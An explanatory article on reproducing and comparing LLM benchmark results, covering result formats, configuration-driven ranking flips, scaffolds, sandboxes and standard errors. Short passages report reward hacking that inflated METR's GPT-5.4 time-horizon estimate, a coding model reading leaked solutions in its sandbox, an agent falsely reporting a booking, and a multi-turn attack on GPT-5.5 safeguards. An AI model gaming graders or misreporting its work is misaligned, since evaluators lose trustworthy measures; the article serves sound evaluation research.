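When two runs differ, saved results in the same format can help locate the cause. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for evaluation results, with programs that convert logs from HELM, Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness. Each record has fields for who ran the test, the model, how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings and the meaning of the score. A second file can hold the individual prompts, answers and marks.

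Batzner and colleagues used this format to compare HELM's official records with new runs on local computers. They tested three older open-weight models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks, which gave 42 comparisons. They matched questions by a hash of the full prompt and its first correct answer, then counted how often the official and local marks for the same question were equal.

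In the three comparisons on Entity-Matching, a test in which models decide whether two product listings describe the same item, no questions matched. Both sides had 1,000 questions with the same 1,000 identification numbers, but each number referred to a different pair of products, so a comparison by number alone would have paired unrelated questions. HELM draws the questions at random from a table with a fixed seed. A new version of pandas, a Python package for handling tables, had put the rows in a different order, so the same seed selected different rows. The researchers recovered the official questions by using pandas 2.0.3 and other software from the time of the original run.

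The largest disagreement on matching questions was for Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, where a model draws conclusions from facts and rules written in English. All the official answers were empty and scored zero, while the local answers contained text and earned some marks. The official run used the provider Together.ai, and the local run used Transformers. The settings specified temperature 0 and a stop at the first line break. In the official run, Pythia's answers began with a line break, so the software cut off everything after it. The official zero therefore came from how one provider's output interacted with the stop rule, and it was not a valid measure of Pythia's reasoning.

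On WikiFact, which asks models to complete factual statements, the official and local marks agreed in about 92% of cases for all three models. This test uses temperature 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability $p$ of getting a mark of 1 on a question, two independent runs agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

The first term is the chance that both runs succeed, and the second is the chance that both fail. For $p=0.5$ the runs agree half the time, and for $p=0.04$ they agree 92.3% of the time. Two correctly executed runs of a model that nearly always fails would therefore agree about as often as the researchers found. High agreement between runs isn't evidence that a model is good at a test. The setups also differed slightly, because the official records contain one answer per question and the local ones contain five.

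### What a common format can and cannot diagnose

The shared format makes it easy to detect when two runs used different questions, when answers are empty, and when two scores with the same name measure different things. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity for Llama-2-7B on a set of Wikipedia articles. One program reports 5.47 because it averages over tokens, while another reports 8.79 because it averages over words, although the model assigned the same probability to the text. Recording the unit prevents someone from mistaking the difference for a loss of quality.

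The format often lacks the information needed to find the cause of a difference. The researchers could see from the records that Pythia's official answers were empty, but they had to examine HELM's lower-level files to find the line breaks and the provider. They couldn't tell whether some smaller disagreements, mostly with Pythia, came from the copy of the weights, the precision, the tokeniser or the engine.

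Many records lack even basic settings. The Every Eval Ever collection covers more than 22,000 models and 31 reporting formats. When each format has equal weight, only 23% of records give the temperature and 27% name the platform that ran the model. The platform is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of all individual results. If nobody saved a setting, a converter can only mark it as missing.

The format also doesn't determine which of two results is right. LLaMA 65B has MMLU scores of 63.7% from HELM and 48.8% from lm-evaluation-harness, and the collection accepts both as valid records, each with its framework named. Readers have to decide which test suits their purpose.

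### When the model is no longer available

A complete record of the settings is of little use if nobody can run the model. The spider-sql run used gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. That name was also an alias. In August 2026 it pointed to the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, but the run's log doesn't record which snapshot the run used in March 2024.

OpenAI recommends gpt-5.6-terra as the substitute. The new model may suit someone maintaining a product, but a run on it can't confirm or refute the 2024 score.

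The time available to repeat a run is short by the standards of research. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. The first GPT-5 snapshot, dated 7 August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. If researchers tested it on the first day and published a year later, readers would have about four months to repeat the work. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown through OpenAI's sales team, but few people would do that to check a single table in a paper.

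With open weights, a researcher can keep a copy of the model and publish its hash so that others can confirm they have the same file. Research on internal interventions needs access to the weights anyway, so researchers can usually do this. They also have to preserve the altered model, which for steering means saving the vector, its strength, and the layers and tokens where the software added it.

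Open weights alone don't guarantee a repeatable run. Batzner and colleagues still had access to Pythia's weights, but they couldn't restore the software of the hosted service used for the official run. The Entity-Matching questions also depended on an old version of pandas. A saved copy of the whole software environment, often called a container, would help with the pandas problem, but it can't preserve the GPU, so small differences in rounding may remain.

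### What a repeatable run must publish

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft voluntary guidance on this subject, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March and describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. No later version of the guidance appears to be public.

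According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article from a Swiss technology site, the draft recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure and document inference settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. It also covers budgets, such as a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. Without a shared limit, one system could beat another by using more computing power. For tests of agents, NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, also calls for attention to scaffold design and sandbox configuration, and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 for more detail.

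The list below includes these points and the records that would have explained the failures described above. Evaluators who need to keep their questions secret can publish hashes of the prompts instead of the prompts.

- **Purpose:** what the test is meant to measure, and which result the evaluator planned to report.
- **Model:** the dated snapshot of a hosted model, or the source and hash of the weights, with any conversion, reduction in precision or internal intervention.
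- **Test:** the task's name and version, the framework's version and Git identifier, and the samples that the run actually used.
- **Prompts:** the exact strings after the chat template, and the version of the tokeniser.
- **Inference settings:** temperature, limits on candidate tokens, repetition penalty, seed, reasoning effort, token limit, stop sequences and number of answers per question. The values should include defaults that the evaluator didn't set.
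- **Software and hardware:** the inference engine and its version, the numerical precision, the GPU, the batch settings, any deterministic mode, and the versions of supporting packages.
- **Access:** the API provider, the interface, any service in between, and the dates of the run.
- **Agents:** the scaffold and its version, the tools, the sandbox, and the limits on tokens, time and attempts.
- **Outputs:** every answer before trimming, with the reason it ended, such as an end marker, a stop sequence, the token limit or an error.
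- **Grading:** the rule or judge, its own prompt and settings, every individual mark, and how the score treats errors and missing answers.
- **Repeats:** the number of runs and the score of each, including runs that the evaluator discarded and why.

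## How test settings change scores and rankings

A full record lets another laboratory repeat a run with the same settings. But a laboratory that sets up the same test independently will usually choose a different prompt, temperature or grading method, which may be just as reasonable. If model A beats model B with one set of choices and loses with another, neither result alone shows which model is better.

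### Forty-eight ways to run one test

Li, Fan and Zhuang (*SafetyRepro*, preprint, May 2026) measured how often such reversals happen. They tested three open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five safety-related benchmarks. These cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), social bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs), implicit hate speech (ToxiGen) and exaggerated refusal, or turning down harmless requests (XSTest). Each benchmark had 292 or 295 questions, the same ones in every configuration.

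The researchers varied four settings:

- **Prompt:** the bare question, the question with an instruction to be careful and honest, detailed multiple-choice instructions, or an instruction to reason step by step.
- **Decoding:** always picking the most probable token, or sampling at temperature 0.3 or 0.7. Each sampled score is an average over five seeds.
- **Worked examples:** none, three or five.
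- **Scoring:** free-form scoring, where a pattern extracts the answer from the model's text, or log-likelihood scoring.

Free-form scoring works with every combination of the other settings, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Log-likelihood scoring involves no sampling, so it adds only 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs allows only log-likelihood scoring, so it has 12. Across three models, the total is 612 scores.

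Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% depending on the test settings. Changing only the scoring method moved it by as much as 46.8 points. Mistral scored above 50% on TruthfulQA in half of the 48 configurations and below 50% in the other half. If two laboratories each picked a different configuration at random and used 50% as the pass mark, they would disagree 51% of the time about whether Mistral passed.

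### The flip rate

A setting that raises every model's score by ten points doesn't change their ranking. The ranking changes only if the setting helps one model more than another. To measure this, Li and colleagues compare two models in every configuration and count the wins. If $N_+$ is the number of configurations in which A scores higher, $N_-$ the number in which B scores higher, and $|C|$ the total number of configurations, the flip rate is

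$$\rho_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\min(N_+,N_-)}{|C|}.$$

Suppose A wins in 30 of 48 configurations, B wins in 15, and they tie in 3. The flip rate is the share of configurations that reverse the majority result, which here is 15/48, or about 31%. The chance that two different configurations picked at random have opposite winners is higher, at about 40%.

A flip rate of 0 means one of the models never wins, although the two may tie. The maximum is 0.5, when each model wins half the time.

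The flip rate depends on which configurations the researchers include. If they added 48 more to this example and A won all of them, the rate would fall to 15/96, or 0.16. Adding more wins for A would never bring it to zero, because B's 15 wins would still count. A positive flip rate shows that the ranking can reverse within the chosen set, but its size doesn't measure how often laboratories disagree in practice. A lead of one question in 295 also counts the same as a lead of 20 points.

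### How often the rankings reversed

For each benchmark, Li and colleagues report the flip rate of the pair of models whose ranking reversed most often. They also counted how many of the six possible orderings of the three models occurred. The last column leaves out step-by-step prompts and temperature 0.7, the two settings for which they had the weakest evidence of normal use on these benchmarks.

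| Benchmark | Highest flip rate | Free-form scoring only | Log-likelihood scoring only | Orders found | Orders without the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0.000 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

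On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the configuration, though one of them appears only when temperature 0.7 is among the options. The rankings weren't equally common. Mistral had the highest average score, at 85%, followed by Qwen at 80% and Yi at 76%, and no pair had a flip rate above 0.292.

TruthfulQA has the highest flip rate, but much of it comes from mixing two scoring methods. With log-likelihood scoring, Mistral ranked first, Qwen second and Yi last in all 12 configurations. With free-form scoring, when the prompt was the bare question with no worked examples, Yi ranked first and Qwen last. The two methods measure different things, so both rankings can be correct. But the flip rate is still 0.361 within free-form scoring alone, so the scoring method doesn't explain all the reversals.

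Some configurations were poor tests. The lowest score on both ToxiGen and XSTest was 50.5% for all three models, probably because each model was giving the same answer to almost every question. With step-by-step prompts, the software sometimes failed to find an answer in the model's reply, and in the worst case on ToxiGen it found one in only 48% of replies. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis without the configurations where the software failed on more than 5% of replies, and all six possible rankings of the three models still appeared on XSTest.

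They also found a serious fault in an earlier version of their own code. When a prompt was too long, the code cut off the end, which contained the question. The corrected version cuts from the beginning, so the model may lose some worked examples but always receives the question. This correction and seven smaller ones changed individual scores by up to 51 points. Few papers mention which end of a long prompt their software cuts.

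### Do the reversals go away with larger models?

These were small models, compressed to 4 bits per weight to run on a consumer graphics card. Li and colleagues repeated some of the tests at 16-bit precision. The median score changed by 1.7 points, and the order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons, but Yi's score on XSTest changed by 20.7 points in one configuration.

They also tested larger Qwen and Yi models, with 32 billion and 34 billion parameters respectively, using four configurations. On ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs, the range of scores shrank to a few points. Qwen's range on XSTest, for example, fell from 34.6 points to 6.8. Its range on TruthfulQA grew from 49.4 points to 63.1, and its range on BBQ stayed at about 45. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to settings on some tests, but the experiment shows no general trend. They didn't test whether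 the larger models changed places in the ranking.

Changing one setting at a time is not enough to find these effects. Li and colleagues found that no single setting dominated on any benchmark and that much of the variation in scores came from combinations of settings. For instance, Qwen might outscore Yi on a prompt with no worked examples but score lower when the same prompt includes five. An evaluator who tested four prompts, all without examples, would miss this reversal.

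One proposed disclosure form would help readers judge a score by listing the exact configuration, the range of scores in other configurations, the stability of the ranking and the settings that nobody varied. Its designers acknowledge that whoever fills in the form also chooses the configurations. A company could list ten similar ones that all favour its model. Fixing the list before anyone sees the results prevents later changes, but the list can still be one-sided. Independent evaluators could reduce this problem by choosing the configurations themselves.

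### One model in three frameworks

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B through lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect with the same nominal settings: 16-bit precision, the most probable token chosen at each step, no worked examples, 300 questions and seed 42.

| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
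| BBQ | – | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

The range for BBQ covers only two frameworks, because the version of lm-evaluation-harness they used had no BBQ task.

Li and colleagues warn against treating these gaps as a measure of how much the choice of framework matters, because each framework scores something different. For TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. HELM puts the question and all the answers into one prompt and ranks the possible responses to it. Inspect labels the answers with letters and has the model choose one. The frameworks also lay out the conversation differently. Each drew its own 300 questions, so the samples may differ, which could explain a gap of a few points but not one of 22.

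The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, which would require editing the tasks in each framework until only one difference remained, such as letters versus full answers. The results show that a list of settings isn't enough to reproduce a score in another framework. If a laboratory's own model scores 65% in Inspect and Qwen scores 46% in lm-evaluation-harness, the laboratory can't conclude that its model is better until it runs both in the same framework.

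Frameworks can also differ in small ways. Epoch AI compared the settings that four software libraries use for GPQA Diamond. For models accessed through an API, lm-evaluation-harness uses temperature 0 by default. OpenAI's simple-evals uses 0.5, and the code that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models uses 1.0. The first two prompt the model to think step by step, while the third prompts it for only the letter of the answer. Some versions add a system message such as "You are a helpful assistant."

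Epoch AI tested gpt-oss at high reasoning effort on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so six points correspond to about 12 questions, and Epoch AI found the differences statistically insignificant. Scores also varied within this range when it repeated the test with the same implementation. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the settings mattered, although it can't rule out a small effect. The Decoder, however, reported the range as an effect of the configuration.

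Epoch AI concludes that prompts usually have little influence when a modern reasoning model takes a simple test like this one. That doesn't contradict *SafetyRepro*, which used older, smaller models and also changed the scoring method. Results from either experiment may not apply to agents, whose prompts also explain how to use tools.

### Scaffolds

On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of the set-up, and finds that it affects weaker models especially. One likely reason is that a weaker model may need the scaffold to try again after a tool returns a confusing error message that a strong model can recover from.

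A larger gap appeared on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work on a computer's command line. An audit of this benchmark kept the OpenAI models the same but replaced the Codex scaffold with Terminus-2, and accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, according to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a Hugging Face guide. The gap narrowed when the agents had more time for each task, so the auditors attribute it more to the time limit than to a difference in ability.

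Some scaffolds help a model continue after its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, fills up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in tests of attacking simulated computer networks when its scaffold used compaction, which preserves the information needed for the task as the interaction grows. If an agent finds a password at step 20 and needs it at step 300, a scaffold that deletes the oldest text makes the agent search again, while one that keeps a summary could preserve the password. The two scores would differ even though the model is equally good at finding passwords.

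An agent's score can depend on the simulated user as well as the scaffold. In tau-bench, a second model plays the customer who asks for help, and Epoch AI points out that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the result. A customer who gives all the necessary details at once makes the task easier than one who has to be asked for each. Scores from reports that use different customer models aren't directly comparable, even if the agent and scaffold are identical.

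### Token budgets and retries

An agent that works on a task for longer may solve more of it. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents attacked simulated networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the highest budget, so the result is a lower bound on what the models could do with more tokens. The score at 10 million tokens alone would understate what an attacker with more money could achieve.

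A larger budget can also change a ranking. One model may score higher on a small budget because it works quickly, but then stop making progress, while a slower model eventually solves more tasks if the budget is large enough. A graph of both models' scores at several budgets shows where the ranking changes.

The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

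$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose model A always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the others, while model B has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, A scores 50% and B is expected to score 30%. If each model gets three attempts and needs only one to succeed, A still scores 50%, but B's expected score rises to 66%. The one-attempt score is more useful to someone who needs the model to work the first time, and the three-attempt score to someone who can try again and recognise a correct solution.

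When repeated attempts are possible, OpenAI recommends that evaluators also consider reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs \$20 and 5% succeed, a success costs \$400 on average. That may be too much for a company that wants to repair a minor bug, but it would be cheap for a criminal who wants to break into a bank, so a 5% success rate isn't necessarily reassuring. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and more attempts won't help if the agent makes the same mistake each time.

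Reports often omit limits such as those on tool calls and tokens. *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, Chlebus's slides about evaluation at the chip company NVIDIA, notes that readers may be unable to tell from a published score whether an agent could make 10 tool calls, 50 or an unlimited number, or which search engine it used. They also may not know whether the evaluator counted answers that exceeded the token limit as wrong or left them out. Since the release of Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA has published its full evaluation configurations with its models.

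### The sandbox

In Inspect, the framework and the model run outside the sandbox. When the model asks to execute a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and returns the result. The UK's AISI chose this design partly for security, because only actions that Inspect starts can take place inside the sandbox. The sandbox can also change a score even if the model stays the same, because the evaluator decides which files and programs are in it, how much memory it has and whether it can reach the internet.

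A sandbox can make a task too easy. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained the complete history of each software project, including changes made after the bug was reported. The model read the existing solutions instead of writing its own. Removing the later history would change the score, even with the same model and scaffold.

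A sandbox can also prevent an agent from finishing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 330 problems would score 69% if only those 477 counted, but 66% if all 500 did. As with answers that a judge fails to grade, the missing 23 may have been harder than the rest, for instance if most came from large projects that needed more memory.

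### What counts as a success

A grader can check either what an agent writes or what it has done. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, so a grader that reads only the agent's final message could pass the agent even if it never made the booking.

Checking the outcome doesn't always show how the agent reached it. The Hugging Face guide rebuilds a task in which an agent analyses measurements of graphene, a form of carbon. The agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a spectrum and calculate a ratio that indicates defects in the material. PyTorchKR reports that a simple script got the expected ratio in all eight test cases by reading the height of each peak, without fitting any curves. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide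 adds a check of the fitted values for each peak.

Each of the six models attempted every case three times, which makes 24 runs per model. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its runs, 11 because it produced no result file and two because its fit was wrong. The saved transcripts suggest that it usually failed before there was an analysis to grade, so its score of 46% may understate how many of the spectra it could analyse. If a different scaffold had reminded it to save its results and all 11 files had been correct, it would have scored 92%. Nobody knows how many would have been correct, but a new run with such a reminder could show it.

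Evaluators must also decide how to score cheating. OpenAI calls it reward hacking when a system gets a high score through a shortcut that the evaluator didn't intend. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, with four honest successes, three successes through cheating and three failures. If the evaluator accepts every success, the score is 70%, which measures how often the agent passes the grader's check. If cheating counts as failure, the score is 40%, which measures how often the agent succeeds without cheating. If the evaluator removes the three attempts that involved cheating, the score is 57%. This estimates how often the agent would succeed if it didn't cheat, but only if the tasks on which it cheated were no harder than the others.

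The rule for counting successes has affected a widely watched measure of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. When METR counted only successes without it, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both estimates used the same answers from the same model.

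### One set-up for all models or the best one for each

Giving every model the same scaffold and budget makes scores easier to compare. If one model then scores 60% and another 55%, neither the tools nor the amount of computing can explain the gap. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it is hard to attribute a change in an agent's performance to one of its components. A shared set-up removes some of the possible explanations. It also saves money, since testing several agents on the ExploitBench benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits per agent.

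A shared set-up may suit one model better than another. For example, a scaffold designed for one company's models may describe tools in a format that is rare in another company's training data. Suppose model A beats model B by 60% to 55% in a shared scaffold, but B wins by 70% to 64% when each uses the scaffold its developer recommends. Neither result shows which model is more capable in general, because the shared scaffold may favour A in the first test and B's lead in the second may come from its own scaffold. A customer who plans to buy the complete product will care more about the second result, while a developer who already has a scaffold will care more about a test with that scaffold.

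The same difficulty arises without tools. In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) compared diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill in the gaps over several steps. These models can fill in one or more tokens per step, in different orders. The researchers used the same method for every model instead of the settings its developers had released. This makes the comparison more controlled, but a model may score lower than its developers reported because the shared method suits it less well. The researchers' largest model led comparable models on the programming test HumanEval at every speed above one token per step. This result is about faster decoding and doesn't show which model would score highest with its own best settings.

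Giving each model its strongest set-up avoids some of this unfairness but introduces another kind. Evaluators may spend weeks improving the scaffold for a famous model and an afternoon on the others. They may also try 20 versions of a scaffold on the test questions and report the best result, which raises the score partly by luck. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. Evaluators can limit both problems by developing the scaffolds on separate practice tasks and spending the same amount of time and money on each model.

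OpenAI argues in its playbook that the right choice depends on the claim. It separates three kinds:

| Claim | Suitable set-up | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| A system is capable of a certain kind of task | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | How the evaluators drew out the ability, what it cost and why the set-up is realistic |
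| One system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared scaffold or a fixed group of scaffolds chosen in advance | The shared settings, the cost and the known limits of the comparison |
| A system's safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack within the means of a particular kind of attacker | The safeguards, the method of attack and the attacker's budget |

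If a model fails a dangerous task in a simple scaffold, the result may be useful for comparing it with other models in that scaffold, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. In a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute used Codex to build a custom scaffold that repeated a successful attack across many turns and requests. A test with single prompts might not have shown how well this attack worked. But an evaluator who assumes a budget that no realistic attacker has would exaggerate the risk.

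OpenAI cites METR's practice as an appropriate use of a fixed set-up for comparisons. METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small group of scaffolds within each set of estimates. When it added tasks and moved from its older framework, Vivaria, to Inspect, it retested models under the new conditions. Without the retests, a higher score for a newer model could have come from the change of framework.

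OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and following its advice would often raise the models' capability scores. It asks evaluators to run at least one capability test of its models through its own product, Codex. This is reasonable because many customers use the models that way. OpenAI also suggests Codex CLI as an example of a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies. Its code is open to inspection, but it may not work equally well with every company's models. Repeating the comparison in a second, independent scaffold would show whether the ranking depends on Codex.

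The playbook doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. No set-up is obviously the "strongest" for measuring how often a model flatters users or refuses harmless requests. A prompt that makes a model refuse as often as possible would show that refusal can happen, but not how often users will experience it. To measure propensities, evaluators need prompts and tools that resemble normal use, and they can test a range of configurations to see how much the behaviour varies.

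Researchers testing an internal intervention can also use the flip rate, with the original model as A and the altered model as B. If the altered model scores lower in 25 configurations and higher in 23, the intervention has no consistent effect on the score.

### Current practice with agents

Evaluators increasingly publish the parts of an agent test so that others can change them one at a time. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), the Hugging Face guide with the graphene task, recommends starting from existing open tasks, environments and tools so that builders can spend more of their time on specialist knowledge and on checking whether the results support their claims. According to PyTorchKR, the guide treats the task, environment, grader, transcripts and results as separate parts and sets out which to publish and which to protect. For instance, a benchmark's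 owner might publish the environment but keep the reference answers private.

The graphene test is a development set of only eight artificial spectra, so its scores cannot support a general ranking of the six models. Its records are public, and other researchers can check the 13 failures or run the task in a different scaffold.

*Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes a larger test, run on Hugging Face's servers. Six open models attempted Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a private Google benchmark in which each task is a container holding a whole project. A scaffold guides the model through tens or hundreds of tool calls, and grading may require another container and a model as judge. Such a test would usually need a powerful computer running for a day. A hosted service lets more people repeat it, but they depend on that service for the sandbox and the records, much as users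 of OpenAI's hosted platform depended on OpenAI. Rogge published the code for the runs. The scaffolds he used weren't built for this benchmark, so a low score could be due to a weak model or to a poor fit between the scaffold and the benchmark.

In its own benchmark runs, Epoch AI uses Inspect, leaves the system prompt empty and sets the temperature to the default of each model's API. These defaults can differ, so two models may run at different temperatures under the same rule, but each runs as its developer intended. An evaluator could instead set every model to 0.7, which keeps the temperature the same, but one developer may have recommended 0.7 and another 1.0. Either approach is defensible if the report gives the temperature used for each model.

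## What sampling error, faulty questions and leaked answers do to a score

Even when an evaluator fixes every setting, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. A model that gets 70% on 300 questions would probably get a slightly different percentage on another 300 of the same kind. Statistical methods can estimate the size of this sampling error, but they can't correct for a wrong reference answer or for a question whose answer the model learned in training.

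### The standard error of a score

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from one random set of $n$ questions to another. For 210 right answers out of 300, it is 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 65% to 75% in this case. OpenAI's spider-sql run, with 20 right answers out of 25, has a standard error of 8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 questions, *Safety Game* (2025) reports standard errors below 0.47 points.

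The formula treats every question as independent, but a reading test may have ten questions about each of 30 passages. A model that misunderstands one passage can get several of its questions wrong. For such tests, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for related answers within each group. If every group has $m$ questions and the correlation between two marks in a group is $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, it rises from 2.6 points to 4.4.

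Repeated answers to one question need different treatment. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance that comes from the choice of questions, $V_q$, from the variance that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, $V_a$. With $K$ answers to each question,

$$SE^2=\frac{V_q+V_a/K}{n}.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and scores 50%. If it always gets the same half right, the repeats add no information and the standard error is 5 points. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report 1.6 points, which would be correct only if the model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The safe method is to average the ten marks for each question and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

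### Comparing two scores on the same questions

Suppose a researcher changes a model and runs the same 300 questions before and after. The original gets 210 right and the changed model gets 222, so the score rises from 70% to 74%. If the two runs had used separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{300}+\frac{0.74\times0.26}{300}}=0.037.$$

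The difference is about 1.1 times its standard error, a ratio called $z$. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 28% of the time.

But the questions were the same, and the saved marks show what happened to each one:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 202 | 8 | 210 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 222 | 78 | 300 |

The changed model gained 20 answers and lost 8. With $g$ gains and $l$ losses, the standard error of the paired difference is

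$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{g+l}{n}-\left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2\right]}=0.017.$$

Now $z$ is about 2.3, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points. The paired calculation is more precise because hard questions are hard for both versions of the model, so their difficulty mostly cancels out.

McNemar's test uses the same information. It ignores the 272 questions whose marks didn't change and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would be if gains and losses were equally likely. The exact form of the test gives a probability of 3.6% in this example. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses that form to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama.

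The two totals aren't enough for either paired calculation. A model that gained 60 correct answers and lost 48 would also go from 210 to 222, but the standard error would be 3.5 points and $z$ only 1.2. Researchers therefore need each question's mark from both runs. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduced a Python library that calculates paired tests from such records and can read output from lm-evaluation-harness and HELM.

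Averaging repeated answers can make the comparison still more precise. For HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of typical models that solve about half of them can detect a difference of about 11 points at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests, Wang found that random variation in the answers usually contributed more to paired differences than the choice of questions did. Running the same questions several times can therefore be an easy way to improve precision, until most of the remaining error comes from the questions.

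### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no harm"

Suppose a different change loses 16 answers and gains 10, so the score falls from 70% to 68%. The paired standard error is 1.7 points and $z$ is −1.2. The drop isn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 1.3. The data are compatible with both no harm and a loss that many users would notice. With only 30 questions, the interval would be much wider, and a researcher could report "no significant drop" after almost any change.

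To support a claim of no harm, the researcher needs a margin, the largest acceptable drop, and the test has to rule out any larger drop. In this example, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 4.8 points, so the result passes with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2.

The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen a bound of 4.8 can choose a margin of 5. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changes to activations in tool-using models, reports one comparison with a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five intervals fell inside the margin, but *PRISM* labels the result exploratory and says that nobody had independently established that a difference of 7 points is negligible.

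A claim that two models are equivalent also has to rule out an improvement larger than the margin. The usual method runs one test for each direction. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies it to compressed models, whose weights have been rounded, and estimates the number of questions as

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,d}{m^2},$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which the two models get different marks and $m$ is the margin. If 8.7% of marks change, as in the last example, a 2-point margin takes about 1,340 questions. A 1-point margin takes four times as many.

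When the true difference is zero, this formula gives the test in each direction an 80% chance of succeeding. Establishing equivalence requires both tests to succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time, though Singh gives the figure as 80%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the chance of establishing equivalence to 80% and increases the required sample size by nearly 40%. A researcher who only wants to rule out harm needs the test in one direction, so the original formula is sufficient.

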